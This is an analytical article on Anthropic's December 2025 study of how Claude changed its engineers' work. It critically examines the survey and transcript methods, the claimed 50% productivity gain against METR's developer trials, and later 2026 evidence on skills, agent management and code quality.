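# Anthropic's December 2025 study of how AI is changing its own staff's work

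## What Anthropic studied and how much work its staff gave to Claude

Anthropic is an American company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Another product, Claude Code, lets Claude work on a programmer's own files. The programmer types a request, and Claude reads the code, edits it, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, recorded the public preview on 24 February 2025 and described the tool as a powerful "agent". An agent in this sense is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with limited human input.

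On 2 December 2025 Anthropic (2025) published *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, a study of its own engineers and researchers. Saffron Huang led the project, with Bryan Seethor, Esin Durmus, Kunal Handa, Miles McCain, Michael Stern and Deep Ganguli as co-authors. The company's earlier economic research had covered the labor market as a whole, while this study looked closely at some of the earliest adopters of AI. The researchers argued that what was happening to these engineers might later happen to other workers. They also acknowledged that Anthropic's staff are unusual, because they get new models early, work in a fairly stable field and build the technology that is changing other people's jobs. They wrote that the findings probably do not generalize to other organizations for now.

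On average, respondents said Claude let them get 50% more done, and some feared their skills would decline. Both findings are hard to interpret without knowing how much work staff gave Claude and how Anthropic measured it. The data run up to August 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the company's most capable models.

### Whom Anthropic asked, and what

The survey drew 132 replies. Of these, 68 came from posts in several internal channels on Slack, a workplace chat program. For the other 64, the researchers picked 20 teams across research and product from the organizational chart and sent direct messages to five to ten people on each. They sent 207 messages in total, and 31% of recipients responded. The channel posts have no response rate because they had no fixed list of recipients. The researchers then interviewed the first 53 people who replied.

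Anthropic concedes that people with strong opinions about Claude, for or against, were probably more likely to answer, and that people with unremarkable experiences may be missing. Interviewing the people who replied first probably makes this worse, since people who answer a survey about Claude quickly are unlikely to be indifferent to it. The direct messages help a little because they reached people who had not volunteered. But the researchers do not report the two groups' answers separately, so readers can't check whether the volunteers were more enthusiastic.

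Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* has 24 questions, starting with the respondent's name, so staff told their employer, under their own names, how useful they found its product. The researchers list this as a weakness of the study, acknowledge that people may have inflated their praise, and recommend collecting responses anonymously in future work.

Respondents first answered questions about their experience, team and role, then described their use of AI twelve months earlier and at the time of the survey. They rated how often they used Claude for eleven kinds of coding task, and how it changed the time they spent and the amount they produced on each. They estimated how much of their Claude-assisted work nobody would otherwise have done, how much of it they would have disliked doing themselves, and how much of their work as a whole they could "fully delegate". In the last two questions,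 they made forecasts for a year ahead. The published study leaves out those forecasts, so readers cannot now check them against what happened.

For nearly every percentage on the form, respondents chose among bands 20 points wide. Someone who uses Claude for 21% of their work ticks the same box as someone who uses it for 39%, so the published averages are less precise than they look. On average, respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work in August 2025, up from 28% a year earlier. A change of three or four points would mean very little, but the width of the bands is much less likely to explain a doubling.

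Memory is a bigger concern for that comparison, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people were recalling their habits from a year before. Anyone hired within the year had to recall their habits in a previous job. The wording also differs, since the questions about the past cover "Claude/other AI tools" and the questions about the present cover only Claude. If respondents took that wording literally, the earlier figure includes tools that the later one leaves out, and the real growth was larger than the published figure.

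The third source is a set of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025, which do not depend on people's memory. Each transcript records one working session between a person and Claude Code. The researchers chose Claude Code because respondents said it made up most of their use. They analyzed the transcripts with what Anthropic calls its privacy-preserving analysis tool, software that sorts and scores large numbers of conversations. The February transcripts date from around Claude Code's public launch, so the comparison starts when both the product and people's habits with it were new.

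These transcripts can show how the mix of work changed but not how much work there was, because the researchers sampled in proportion within each period. If debugging fell from half of all sessions to a quarter while the number of sessions tripled, staff would be doing 50% more debugging with Claude, but the sample would show only the fall in its share.

### What staff handed over, and what they kept

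Anthropic found that the most common daily uses of Claude in August 2025 were debugging (finding and fixing errors) and understanding existing code. Of the respondents, 55% used Claude every day for debugging, 42% to understand existing code, and 37% to build new features.

When the researchers asked how much work people could fully delegate to Claude, more than half chose the lowest band, 0-20%, so a sizable minority must have thought they could delegate more than a fifth. The lowest band has no separate option for zero, so it includes both people who would delegate nothing unchecked and people who would delegate nearly a fifth of their work. The form also doesn't define "fully delegate", and the researchers note that some respondents may have meant work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. The question is also about what people *could* delegate, which may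 differ from what they did delegate.

Even with that slack, the two answers are far apart. Staff used Claude in well over half of their work, but most would hand over at most a fifth of it completely, so they kept working on most of what they gave to Claude. In their explanations, they described going back and forth with Claude and checking what it produced, especially when the work was complex or a mistake would be serious.

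In interviews, engineers repeatedly said they gave Claude tasks whose results were much easier to check than to produce. They also had it write code whose quality did not matter much, such as throwaway code for research or for tracking down a bug. They liked to hand over self-contained parts of a project, because Claude could do these without knowing everything about the rest. Several used it for simple problems in areas they knew poorly. One, who did not know the Linux operating system or the version-control program Git very well, found that Claude made up for the lack of experience.

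Boredom also affected what staff gave to Claude. One engineer reported being less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was, and respondents estimated that 44% of their Claude-assisted work was work they would not have enjoyed. Staff often did short tasks themselves. One person would probably not use Claude for anything under ten minutes. Another said the biggest obstacle was the "cold start problem". Claude starts a session without much of what a team member knows about the team's code, and writing it all down can take longer than doing the task.

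Most of these criteria weigh the time needed to explain a task and check the result, plus the damage if an error slips through, against the time and tedium of doing the task by hand. This is an interpretation of the interviews (nobody in them puts it as a formula), but it helps explain why a group that used Claude so much gave such low answers about delegation. A better model makes fewer errors, which reduces the checking and the damage. It reduces the explaining less, at least until the model can retrieve the team's knowledge on its own.

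Engineers disagreed about whether to use Claude inside or outside their own expertise. Some saved it for peripheral work, while others preferred to use it on familiar subjects, where they could tell whether the output was right. A security engineer's example supports the second approach. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented junior engineer might suggest, and it took experience to see the problem. Other engineers used Claude for both kinds of work, giving firm directions on subjects they knew and asking for options on subjects they didn't.

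In interviews, staff said they kept high-level thinking, strategy, and design decisions that require knowledge of the organization or "taste". Consistent with this, survey respondents reported their smallest gains on design and planning. Many also said the boundary between their work and Claude's was a "moving target" that they redrew as the models improved.

One engineer compared the growth of trust to learning to rely on Google Maps. At first the engineer used the app only for unknown routes, and similarly asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language they did not know, but wrote their own Python. Later they used the app for routes they knew except for the last mile. By the time of the interview they used it for their daily commute and accepted its detours without question, and they used Claude Code in much the same way. The comparison describes well how the habit forms, but it is weaker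 as a justification, because a driver learns within the hour that a detour was a mistake, while a flaw in software can go unnoticed for months.

### What changed in the transcripts

The transcripts record what people did with Claude Code over the same period, so they offer a check on these accounts. The first three measures below are averages per transcript, and the last two are shares of all transcripts.

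| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of tool calls without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The complexity scale runs from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for work that would take a human expert weeks or months. Anthropic's example of a task at the February average is fixing errors that occur when a Python program tries to load a module. Its example at the August average is building and tuning a caching system, which stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. The second task is clearly harder. But a loading error is usually a small fix, and it is odd that one rates above the middle of this scale, so the direction of the change seems more trustworthy than its size.

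A tool call is one action that Claude takes through an outside tool, such as editing a file or running a command. The researchers found the longest unbroken run of tool calls in each transcript and averaged those maximums to get 21.2, so a typical run is shorter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, gives an average of around ten actions per prompt. This lower figure does not show a decline after August, because the two studies cover different users and the first averages only the longest run in each transcript, while the second averages across prompts.

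The number of human turns (messages the person writes to Claude) fell by a third while the tasks became more complex, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the fall.

A transcript could count toward more than one kind of task. The growth in new features and in design may mean that Claude had become better at them, but the researchers say teams may just have started using Claude Code for different parts of their work. The tenfold rise in design and planning seems to conflict slightly with the interviews, in which people kept design for themselves. One likely explanation is that people asked Claude for plans but still made the decisions. In the later study, Anthropic had a model list the decisions in each session and attribute each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). If Anthropic's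 own engineers split the work in a similar way, the rise in design and planning is consistent with the interviews.

The researchers also classed 8.6% of the August tasks as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that people would normally put off. Some fixes were small, such as creating shortcuts for the terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. Others were larger, such as tidying code to make it easier to maintain or building a tool to display performance. The researchers link this to their survey finding that staff now make more such improvements, but they give no February figure, so the transcripts alone don't show whether these fixes increased.

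Anthropic concludes that its engineers were delegating harder work and that Claude needed less oversight. The first conclusion is well supported. Tasks got harder, runs got longer and human turns fell over the same period, and the last two are counts that do not depend on anyone's judgment. The complexity scores and task labels are less certain. In its later study, Anthropic notes that classifiers of this general kind are hard to validate, because a session may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a reliable standard.

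The cause of the change is less clear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as the joint result of the model, the user and the design of the tool, and all three changed between February and August 2025. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Among users in general, new users did so in roughly 20% of sessions and more experienced users in over 40%. A change of settings could therefore make a session look more autonomous without any change in the model. This matters most if clicking "approve" interrupts a run of tool calls, which the 2025 study does not make clear.

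The length of a run also depends on the user's skill in giving instructions. In the later study, Anthropic found that a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. Still, run length is partly related to who makes the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made most of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

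When a session has few human turns, the transcripts do not show whether an engineer read the results line by line afterwards or nobody checked them. Anthropic found that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that as people gain experience, they stop vetting each step and instead step in when something looks wrong. An engineer might therefore let Claude make 21 tool calls in a row even if they would fully delegate less than a fifth of the job.

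The trend among Anthropic's staff continued after the study. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025 the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled. The August figure differs from the 4.1 human turns in the earlier study, so the two series evidently count different things and can't be joined. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which covers the same research, reports that agents waiting for a human accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, and that the share of interactive sessions that staff devoted to managing agents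 had risen from 10% to 22%.

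## Whether Claude made staff 50% more productive

On average, staff said that Claude let them get 50% more done in August 2025, compared with 20% more a year earlier. Their use of Claude rose from 28% to 59% of their work. Anthropic says that both the productivity gain and the use of Claude more than doubled. That is right for the size of the gain, but these figures imply that output itself rose by only 25%, from 1.2 to 1.5 times what a person could do without AI.

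People who used Claude more also tended to report larger gains, and 14% of respondents put theirs above 100%.

### Anthropic's case for the figure

The best support from outside the survey is a count of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a team has accepted into its shared code. When Anthropic adopted Claude Code across its engineering organization, merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%. The researchers say this roughly corroborates the survey. Both measures show an increase, and the pull request count doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

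The two figures match less closely than they appear to, though, because their baselines differ. Staff compared their output with what they would manage without Claude. The 67% is measured against engineers' own output before Claude Code, when many of them were probably using other AI tools. If they already had the 20% gain that staff remembered, the survey implies a further rise of about 25%, well short of 67%. One possible reason for the gap is that a team can merge more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller ones.

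Staff also rated how Claude changed their time and output on each kind of coding task. They reported considerably more output in every category and slightly less time in almost all of them. Both can be true, because someone can spend a little less time on debugging overall and still fix many more bugs. But the form offered only a scale from "significant decrease" to "significant increase", so the ratings support the claim that productivity rose but can't confirm that it rose by 50%.

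The average saving in time was small, but answers clustered at opposite ends of the range, and some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. They generally said that they had to debug and clean up its code, or that code they hadn't written took more effort to understand. Others were happy to spend the extra time. One person now persisted with tasks they would once have given up on immediately, and another did more testing and explored unfamiliar code. Anthropic suspects that the people who saved time were choosing tasks they could check quickly. It does not know what they did with the time they saved.

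Respondents estimated that no one would have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work if Claude hadn't. This included interactive dashboards, tedious but useful documentation and tests, and exploratory work that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem, and compared this to having a million horses instead of one faster car.

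### How the answers became an average

Like the year-ago usage figure, the 20% gain comes from staff's memory. They reported it in the same survey as the 50%. How much a tool helped is harder to remember than how often it was used, because people have to recall their output at the time and also imagine what it would have been without the tool.

The average is also uncertain because respondents answered in bands. The productivity question used the form's usual 20-point bands, plus an open band for anything over 100%. Anthropic had to assign a number to each band to calculate an average, and it does not say which numbers it used.

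This matters most for the open-ended top band, which 14% of respondents ticked. The researchers could have coded it as 110%, the midpoint if it were another 20-point band, or as 200%. Both codes are defensible, because someone who gets 2.1 times as much done ticks the same box as someone who gets four times as much done. Using 200% instead of 110% would raise the average by 0.14 × 90, or 12.6 points. If the published 50% rests on the lower code, the higher one would give about 63%, and if it rests on the higher code, the lower one would give about 37%.

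The result also depends on which number is used for each closed band. Using the bottom of a band instead of the middle lowers the answer of everyone in that band by ten points. Anthropic could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing how many people chose each band.

### More output and more value

Even a precise average productivity gain would not show how much of the gain came from work nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose staff produce 1.5 times their old output, 59% of it is Claude-assisted, and 27% of the assisted work is extra in this sense. The extra work then comes to 1.5 × 0.59 × 0.27, or about 0.24 of the old output, which is nearly half of the 0.5 gain. This calculation is only illustrative, because it combines averages from separate questions and treats a share of work as a share of output.

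If the extra work is worth as much per unit as the rest, the gain in value is also 50%. If it is worth half as much, the gain is about 38%, and if it is worth nothing, about 26%. The last figure is surely too low, since a small fix can save time every day afterwards and an extra experiment sometimes finds something useful.

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, sets out why volume and value come apart. Its example is an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request and makes no difference to documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to measure the gain:

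- On the old tasks, the day's original work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- On the new tasks, the present day's work would once have taken twelve hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%.
- In value, the gain lies somewhere between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for documents that the engineer didn't write. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it is 41%.

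An engineer in this position who says "I get 50% more done" is right about the new tasks but overstates the value. The gap widens as AI gets faster. If a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the same three measures give 67%, 200% and 124%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. The order of these measures assumes that people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly, and METR accepts that it could reverse if they don't.

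Before METR published the note, outside observers had disagreed about the value of the extra work that AI makes easy. In autumn 2025, the AI safety organization Redwood Research published a post titled *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Its author guessed that engineers' productivity gain was less than twofold even where AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code. A reader replied that the quality of accepted code would then have to have fallen a lot, and said they would be surprised by a gain under fourfold. The drop in quality doesn't quite follow, since well-made code can still do something that hardly anyone needed.

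Kahn (2025), the AI editor of the business magazine *Fortune*, treated the extra work as a point in Claude's favor in *How Anthropic’s safety first approach won over big business*, published the day the study came out. He contrasted it with the staff's reluctance to delegate important tasks, which he found telling. He reported the 27% but not the 50% gain. He also asked Anthropic whether the study contradicted what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said about how much of the company's code AI was writing. A spokesperson answered that the sample was small and that the researchers had not set out to survey engineers across the whole company, caveats that apply equally to the 50% gain.

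### METR's trial and Anthropic's reply

The strongest reason to doubt self-reported gains comes from an experiment METR ran between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing and completed 246 of them, taking about two hours on each. For nearly all of the tasks, whether the developer could use AI was decided at random, with even odds. Because the developers defined each task before this was decided, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work up or counting extra lines of code.

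Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The result shows that experienced people can use a tool for months, judge it sincerely, and still be wrong about whether it speeds them up or slows them down. In the terms of Anthropic's survey, these developers thought they were getting 25% more done in the same time when they were getting about 16% less done. Anthropic's staff had newer models and different work, so the result does not show that Claude slowed them down.

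Anthropic's researchers anticipated the comparison and pointed out that the conditions METR linked to the slowdown, such as large codebases and unwritten knowledge, resemble those of the tasks their staff don't delegate to Claude. On this view, the reported gains may reflect skill in choosing what to delegate, "something not accounted for in the METR study".

As stated, the reply is wrong about the trial, because METR's developers could also choose. On tasks where AI was available, their instructions let them use it as much or as little as they found helpful, including not at all. Becker and colleagues labeled 44 screen recordings of such tasks and found that developers used no AI model in 16.4% of them. They note that a developer who can always decline a tool should never be slower for having it, and they attribute part of the slowdown to over-optimism, which led people to use AI where it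 didn't help.

A narrower version of the reply still holds. METR's developers could decide how to do a task, but they could not swap it for one that suited AI better once they knew AI was available, whereas Anthropic's staff can rearrange their whole week. Anthropic's staff may also have had more practice. Only 44% of METR's developers had previously used Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used in the trial, and several said that taking part led them to overuse AI. But there is little evidence that more practice would have made them faster. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. One developer with more experience than that appeared to be faster, but a second then reported having misstated their experience, and including that person's tasks cut the estimated speedup from roughly 25% to about zero.

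A later reanalysis gives a rough idea of how much choosing the right tasks for AI might help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used data from a second METR trial and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Developers seem to have some sense of where AI helps, but even on those tasks the estimated speedup was far below 50%.

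### Evidence from 2026

The second trial began in August 2025, the month of Anthropic's survey. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they cover more than 800 tasks by ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. The table converts METR's time estimates into how much more people get done in the same time, which is what Anthropic asked its staff. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals for the first trial and the intervals METR gives for the second.

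| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Equivalent change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% (+2% to +39%) | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | +22% (−8% to +61%) |
| Late 2025, new recruits | −4% (−15% to +9%) | +4% (−8% to +18%) |

Taken at face value, the results allow for a 50% gain among the returning developers but not among the new recruits, but METR advises against reading them that way. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without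 AI.

All this probably removed the people and tasks that AI would have sped up most, so METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

As trials got harder to run, METR turned to other methods, including an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper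 bound on the true gain because they leave out meetings and other work done without Claude Code, and because they include the full estimated time for tasks that staff would not have done without AI. For example, one staff member would not have made about half of a sample of eight pull requests without AI.

Epoch AI, a research institute, applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code. In the third quarter of 2025, 0.7% of the person-days worked by 41 core contributors produced changes that would have taken an engineer at least 24 hours without AI. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was 8.2%. If Anthropic's engineers followed a similar path, most of the growth in this kind of output came after the survey. Epoch AI warns that its estimates are an upper bound on the time saved.

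Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent said their current tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. Three differently worded questions about the value of their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had intended two of these questions to be nearly equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably, which is a reason to be careful with any survey that uses only one wording. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents may be thinking about the tasks they do now, in which case their reported gains would overstate the increase in value.

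On one of the value questions, respondents gave a median of 1.3 times for March 2025, in retrospect, and 2 times for March 2026. Anthropic's figure of 1.5 for August 2025 falls between them, but self-reports can agree because they share the same bias. METR's own employees, who know better than most how wrong the developers in the first trial were, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR leans weakly toward thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two value questions. It could view public results of the work in two cases, and concluded that both people were overstating the gain.

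Claude probably made Anthropic's staff more productive in August 2025, and 50% is a plausible figure for the growth in their output. Because so much of the extra output was work that nobody had previously thought worth doing, 50% is probably too high as an estimate of the growth in value, though how much too high is a guess.

### What would settle it

A good test would randomize people instead of tasks. Anthropic could assign engineers, or preferably whole teams, to work for a month with or without Claude, and let them choose their own work. Experienced colleagues who didn't know which teams had Claude would then rate the value of what each team delivered. Nobody could hold back tasks, and raters would give little credit for a dashboard that no one needed. METR lists randomizing by developer among its options, but notes that it makes volunteers harder to find and small effects harder to detect.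 An employer with hundreds of engineers would have less trouble with both.

The test would be expensive and have its own bias. Engineers who have worked with Claude for a year may be out of practice without it, so their results from a month without Claude could exaggerate how much it helps. Comparing a new model with an older one would reduce this problem, but would measure only the improvement between the two.

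It would be easier to survey managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, as METR recommends that AI companies do. They may judge it with less bias than the employees would. If the managers or the independent raters put the gain in value at about 50%, that would support the staff's estimate. A result closer to 25% would suggest that most of the extra work had been worth very little.

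## What staff said about skills, colleagues and jobs, and what followed

In the 53 interviews, staff disagreed about how working with Claude was affecting their skills, their working relationships and their prospects. Anthropic's researchers rarely say how many people held each view, so readers can't tell which views were common. The survey's twelve-month forecasts are unpublished, so the interviews are the main record of what staff expected to happen.

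### Wider range and less practice

Many engineers said Claude let them work outside their specialty. Backend engineers, who write the parts of a program that users don't see, built user interfaces, and researchers made visualizations. One backend engineer built a complex interface that surprised the designers, and told them, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it." Work that had taken a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could take a couple of hours.

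The August 2025 transcripts fit these accounts. Front-end work, often to visualize data, made up 7.5% of the Alignment & Safety team's use of Claude Code, and debugging made up just over half of non-technical employees' use. But the transcripts don't show how much of this work employees could have done without Claude.

Engineers who worried about losing depth pointed to what people learn by accident. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads code and documentation that don't help solve it, but comes away with a better understanding of the system. One engineer said this happened less "because Claude can just get you to the problem right away". Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer teammates' questions from memory, but now had to ask the AI. A senior engineer who had learned to code "the hard way" thought a junior would need deliberate effort to keep improving.

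The researchers call the most serious form of this worry the "paradox of supervision". Staff need coding skill to check Claude's work, and relying on Claude may erode that skill. One person worried less about coding alone than about "my ability to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". To keep up their skills, some engineers occasionally did tasks by hand that they knew Claude could do.

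Others thought the lost skills would not be needed again. Early programmers managed memory by hand and wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's instructions. Most programmers now do neither, and on this view programming in plain English is the next such change. One engineer said "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but thought the skills could come back if needed. Another said that worrying about "getting rusty" assumes coding will go back to the way it was, and didn't think it would.

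The comparison with assembly language depends on how reliable Claude is. Programmers can ignore assembly because compilers, the programs that translate their code into machine instructions, very rarely make mistakes. In August 2025, most of Anthropic's staff would hand over no more than a fifth of their work completely, so somebody still had to be able to judge the rest. If Claude became as reliable as a compiler, the engineers who weren't worried about losing these skills would be right.

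### Later evidence on skills

In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin published a randomized trial in which professional software engineers learned to use a new library, a package of ready-made code. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a paper that compares such experiments, engineers who had AI help were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations.

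This supports the worry about junior staff and unfamiliar tools. The trial tested how people learn something new, so it is weaker evidence about whether they lose skills they already have. It also complicates the more positive accounts of staff taking on a wider range of work, since an engineer can finish a task in a new area with Claude and learn little about that area.

How people use the AI seems to matter a lot. Screen recordings from the trial showed that the losses were associated with delegating the work, while people who stayed engaged in the work tended to preserve their learning. In a trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant *raised* scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked it to explain concepts. People who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no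 longer had it. In both trials participants chose how to use the AI, so the people who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions examined whether expertise still helps. A model rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert, and judged whether the session succeeded. On the strictest measure, which requires evidence such as passing tests or committed code, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and users rated intermediate or higher in 28-33%. Experts also recovered more often when a session ran into trouble, meeting the strict measure in 15% of such sessions, compared with 4% for novices.

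Expertise here means understanding the problem, not being able to code. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs met the strict measure 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. This suggests that the relaxed engineers were largely right about writing code, and that the worried ones were right that people need to know enough to direct and correct Claude. Since most of the benefit comes from getting past the novice stage, an expert whose skills faded slightly might not lose much.

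The measures of expertise and success overlap, though. The model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify, and passing tests counted as evidence of success. A user who asks for tests may therefore look more expert and more successful even if the code is no better. The analysis also compares different people rather than tracking the same people's skills over time, so it can't show whether using Claude erodes expertise.

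### Enjoyment and colleagues

Whether engineers missed writing code depended mostly on what they had liked about it. One had programmed for 25 years and called feeling competent "a core part of my professional satisfaction". Another found a day of prompting Claude "not very fun or fulfilling". A third missed getting absorbed in restructuring code but would "gladly give that up" to get so much more done. One engineer had expected to feel scared or bored by now but was excited instead, and had realized, "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code".

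Staff had also begun to ask Claude first when they had questions they used to take to colleagues. One employee estimated that 80-90% of their questions went to Claude, but also said they asked far more questions than before. These changes can offset each other, since someone who asks five times as many questions and sends 80% of them to Claude still asks colleagues as many as before.

About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their teams collaborated. Some of the others were glad not to take up colleagues' time, while others missed the contact or disliked being asked whether they had tried Claude. One senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Shen and Tamkin's trial gives reason to doubt that they learned faster, since people in it with easier access to answers learned less.

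Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that by October 2026 the median employee was spending 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's growth explains some of this, but the increase was 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Claude has evidently not ended contact between colleagues, but meetings are a poor substitute for mentoring, and the figures don't show whether juniors were asking seniors for help again.

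### From writing code to managing agents

Engineers in the 2025 interviews already described themselves as managers of AI agents. One estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code. Another expected to be accountable for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". Many found it "hard to say" what their careers would look like in a few years. One was optimistic in the short term but thought that eventually "AI will end up doing everything". Another described the feeling of "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job".

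*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, an article in the magazine Entrepreneur, put a version of that last remark in its headline. It quotes the researchers as finding "both hope and concern", but the headline includes only the concern. Other interviewees planned to specialize in reviewing AI's work or to spend more time building consensus among people. One was worried about junior developers but optimistic about the profession, expecting better guardrails and ordinary learning from mistakes to help it adapt.

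Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own employment, by Wilmers and colleagues, lets us check these expectations a year later. According to Park (2026), whose *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* summarizes the study in detail for a Korean community of AI developers, the researchers used employment records, logs of AI use, counts of output, staff surveys, calendars and hiring scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees. Park points out that Anthropic was studying itself and published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

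The shift to managing agents happened quickly. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, agents running on their own and agents directed by staff together worked more hours than humans for the first time in March 2026. The six-to-one ratio for August covers only sessions that staff directed, and in the research organization the ratio was 19 to one. Park explains that the researchers added up the hours of all the agents in a session, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that every employee worked 40 hours a week. Ten agents running in parallel for an hour therefore count as ten hours, however little they achieve. The ratio is good evidence of how much staff use agents, but not of how much of the company's work the agents do.

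Agent management, or "meta-work", more than doubled its share of interactive sessions. It includes writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building dashboards to monitor them. The shares are approximate because an automated classifier estimated them from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sees this as an example of a principle from cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that began in the early 1980s. The principle is that automation changes people's work but doesn't necessarily reduce it. One Anthropic engineer complained that agents demand help with opening a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. Hochstein attributes this to the agents having no good model of what the engineer is doing or needs. Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping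 agents busy matters to the business.

Staff in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read everything their agents write in a 168-hour week. Much of that text is presumably working notes that nobody needs to read. Still, even an engineer whose skills are intact now has no time to check everything. The 2025 interviewees hardly mentioned this part of the paradox of supervision.

### More code, and whether it is good code

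Commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Many other things changed at Anthropic in those months, so Wilmers and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of agents. Park describes a comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The researchers compared each engineer's output with their own usual level, and removed changes that affected everyone in a given month. Engineers added substantially more code after they adopted agents.

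This method accounts for the possibility that adopters were always more productive, and for company-wide changes such as a busy quarter, but not for the timing of adoption. If an engineer starts using agents because a large coding project is beginning, the project would have raised their output anyway. The researchers acknowledge that adoption was not random. The comparison group may also be unusual. At a company where one employee described "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything, engineers who use agents fewer than five times a month may have jobs that involve little coding.

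To check quality, the researchers compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had committed in the same month to the same directory. They measured how much was deleted within 90 days, how much was removed to fix bugs, and how often people reversed the changes outright. They also counted signs of shortcuts, such as notes to fix something later. Park reports no difference between the two kinds of code in rates of deletion or reversal.

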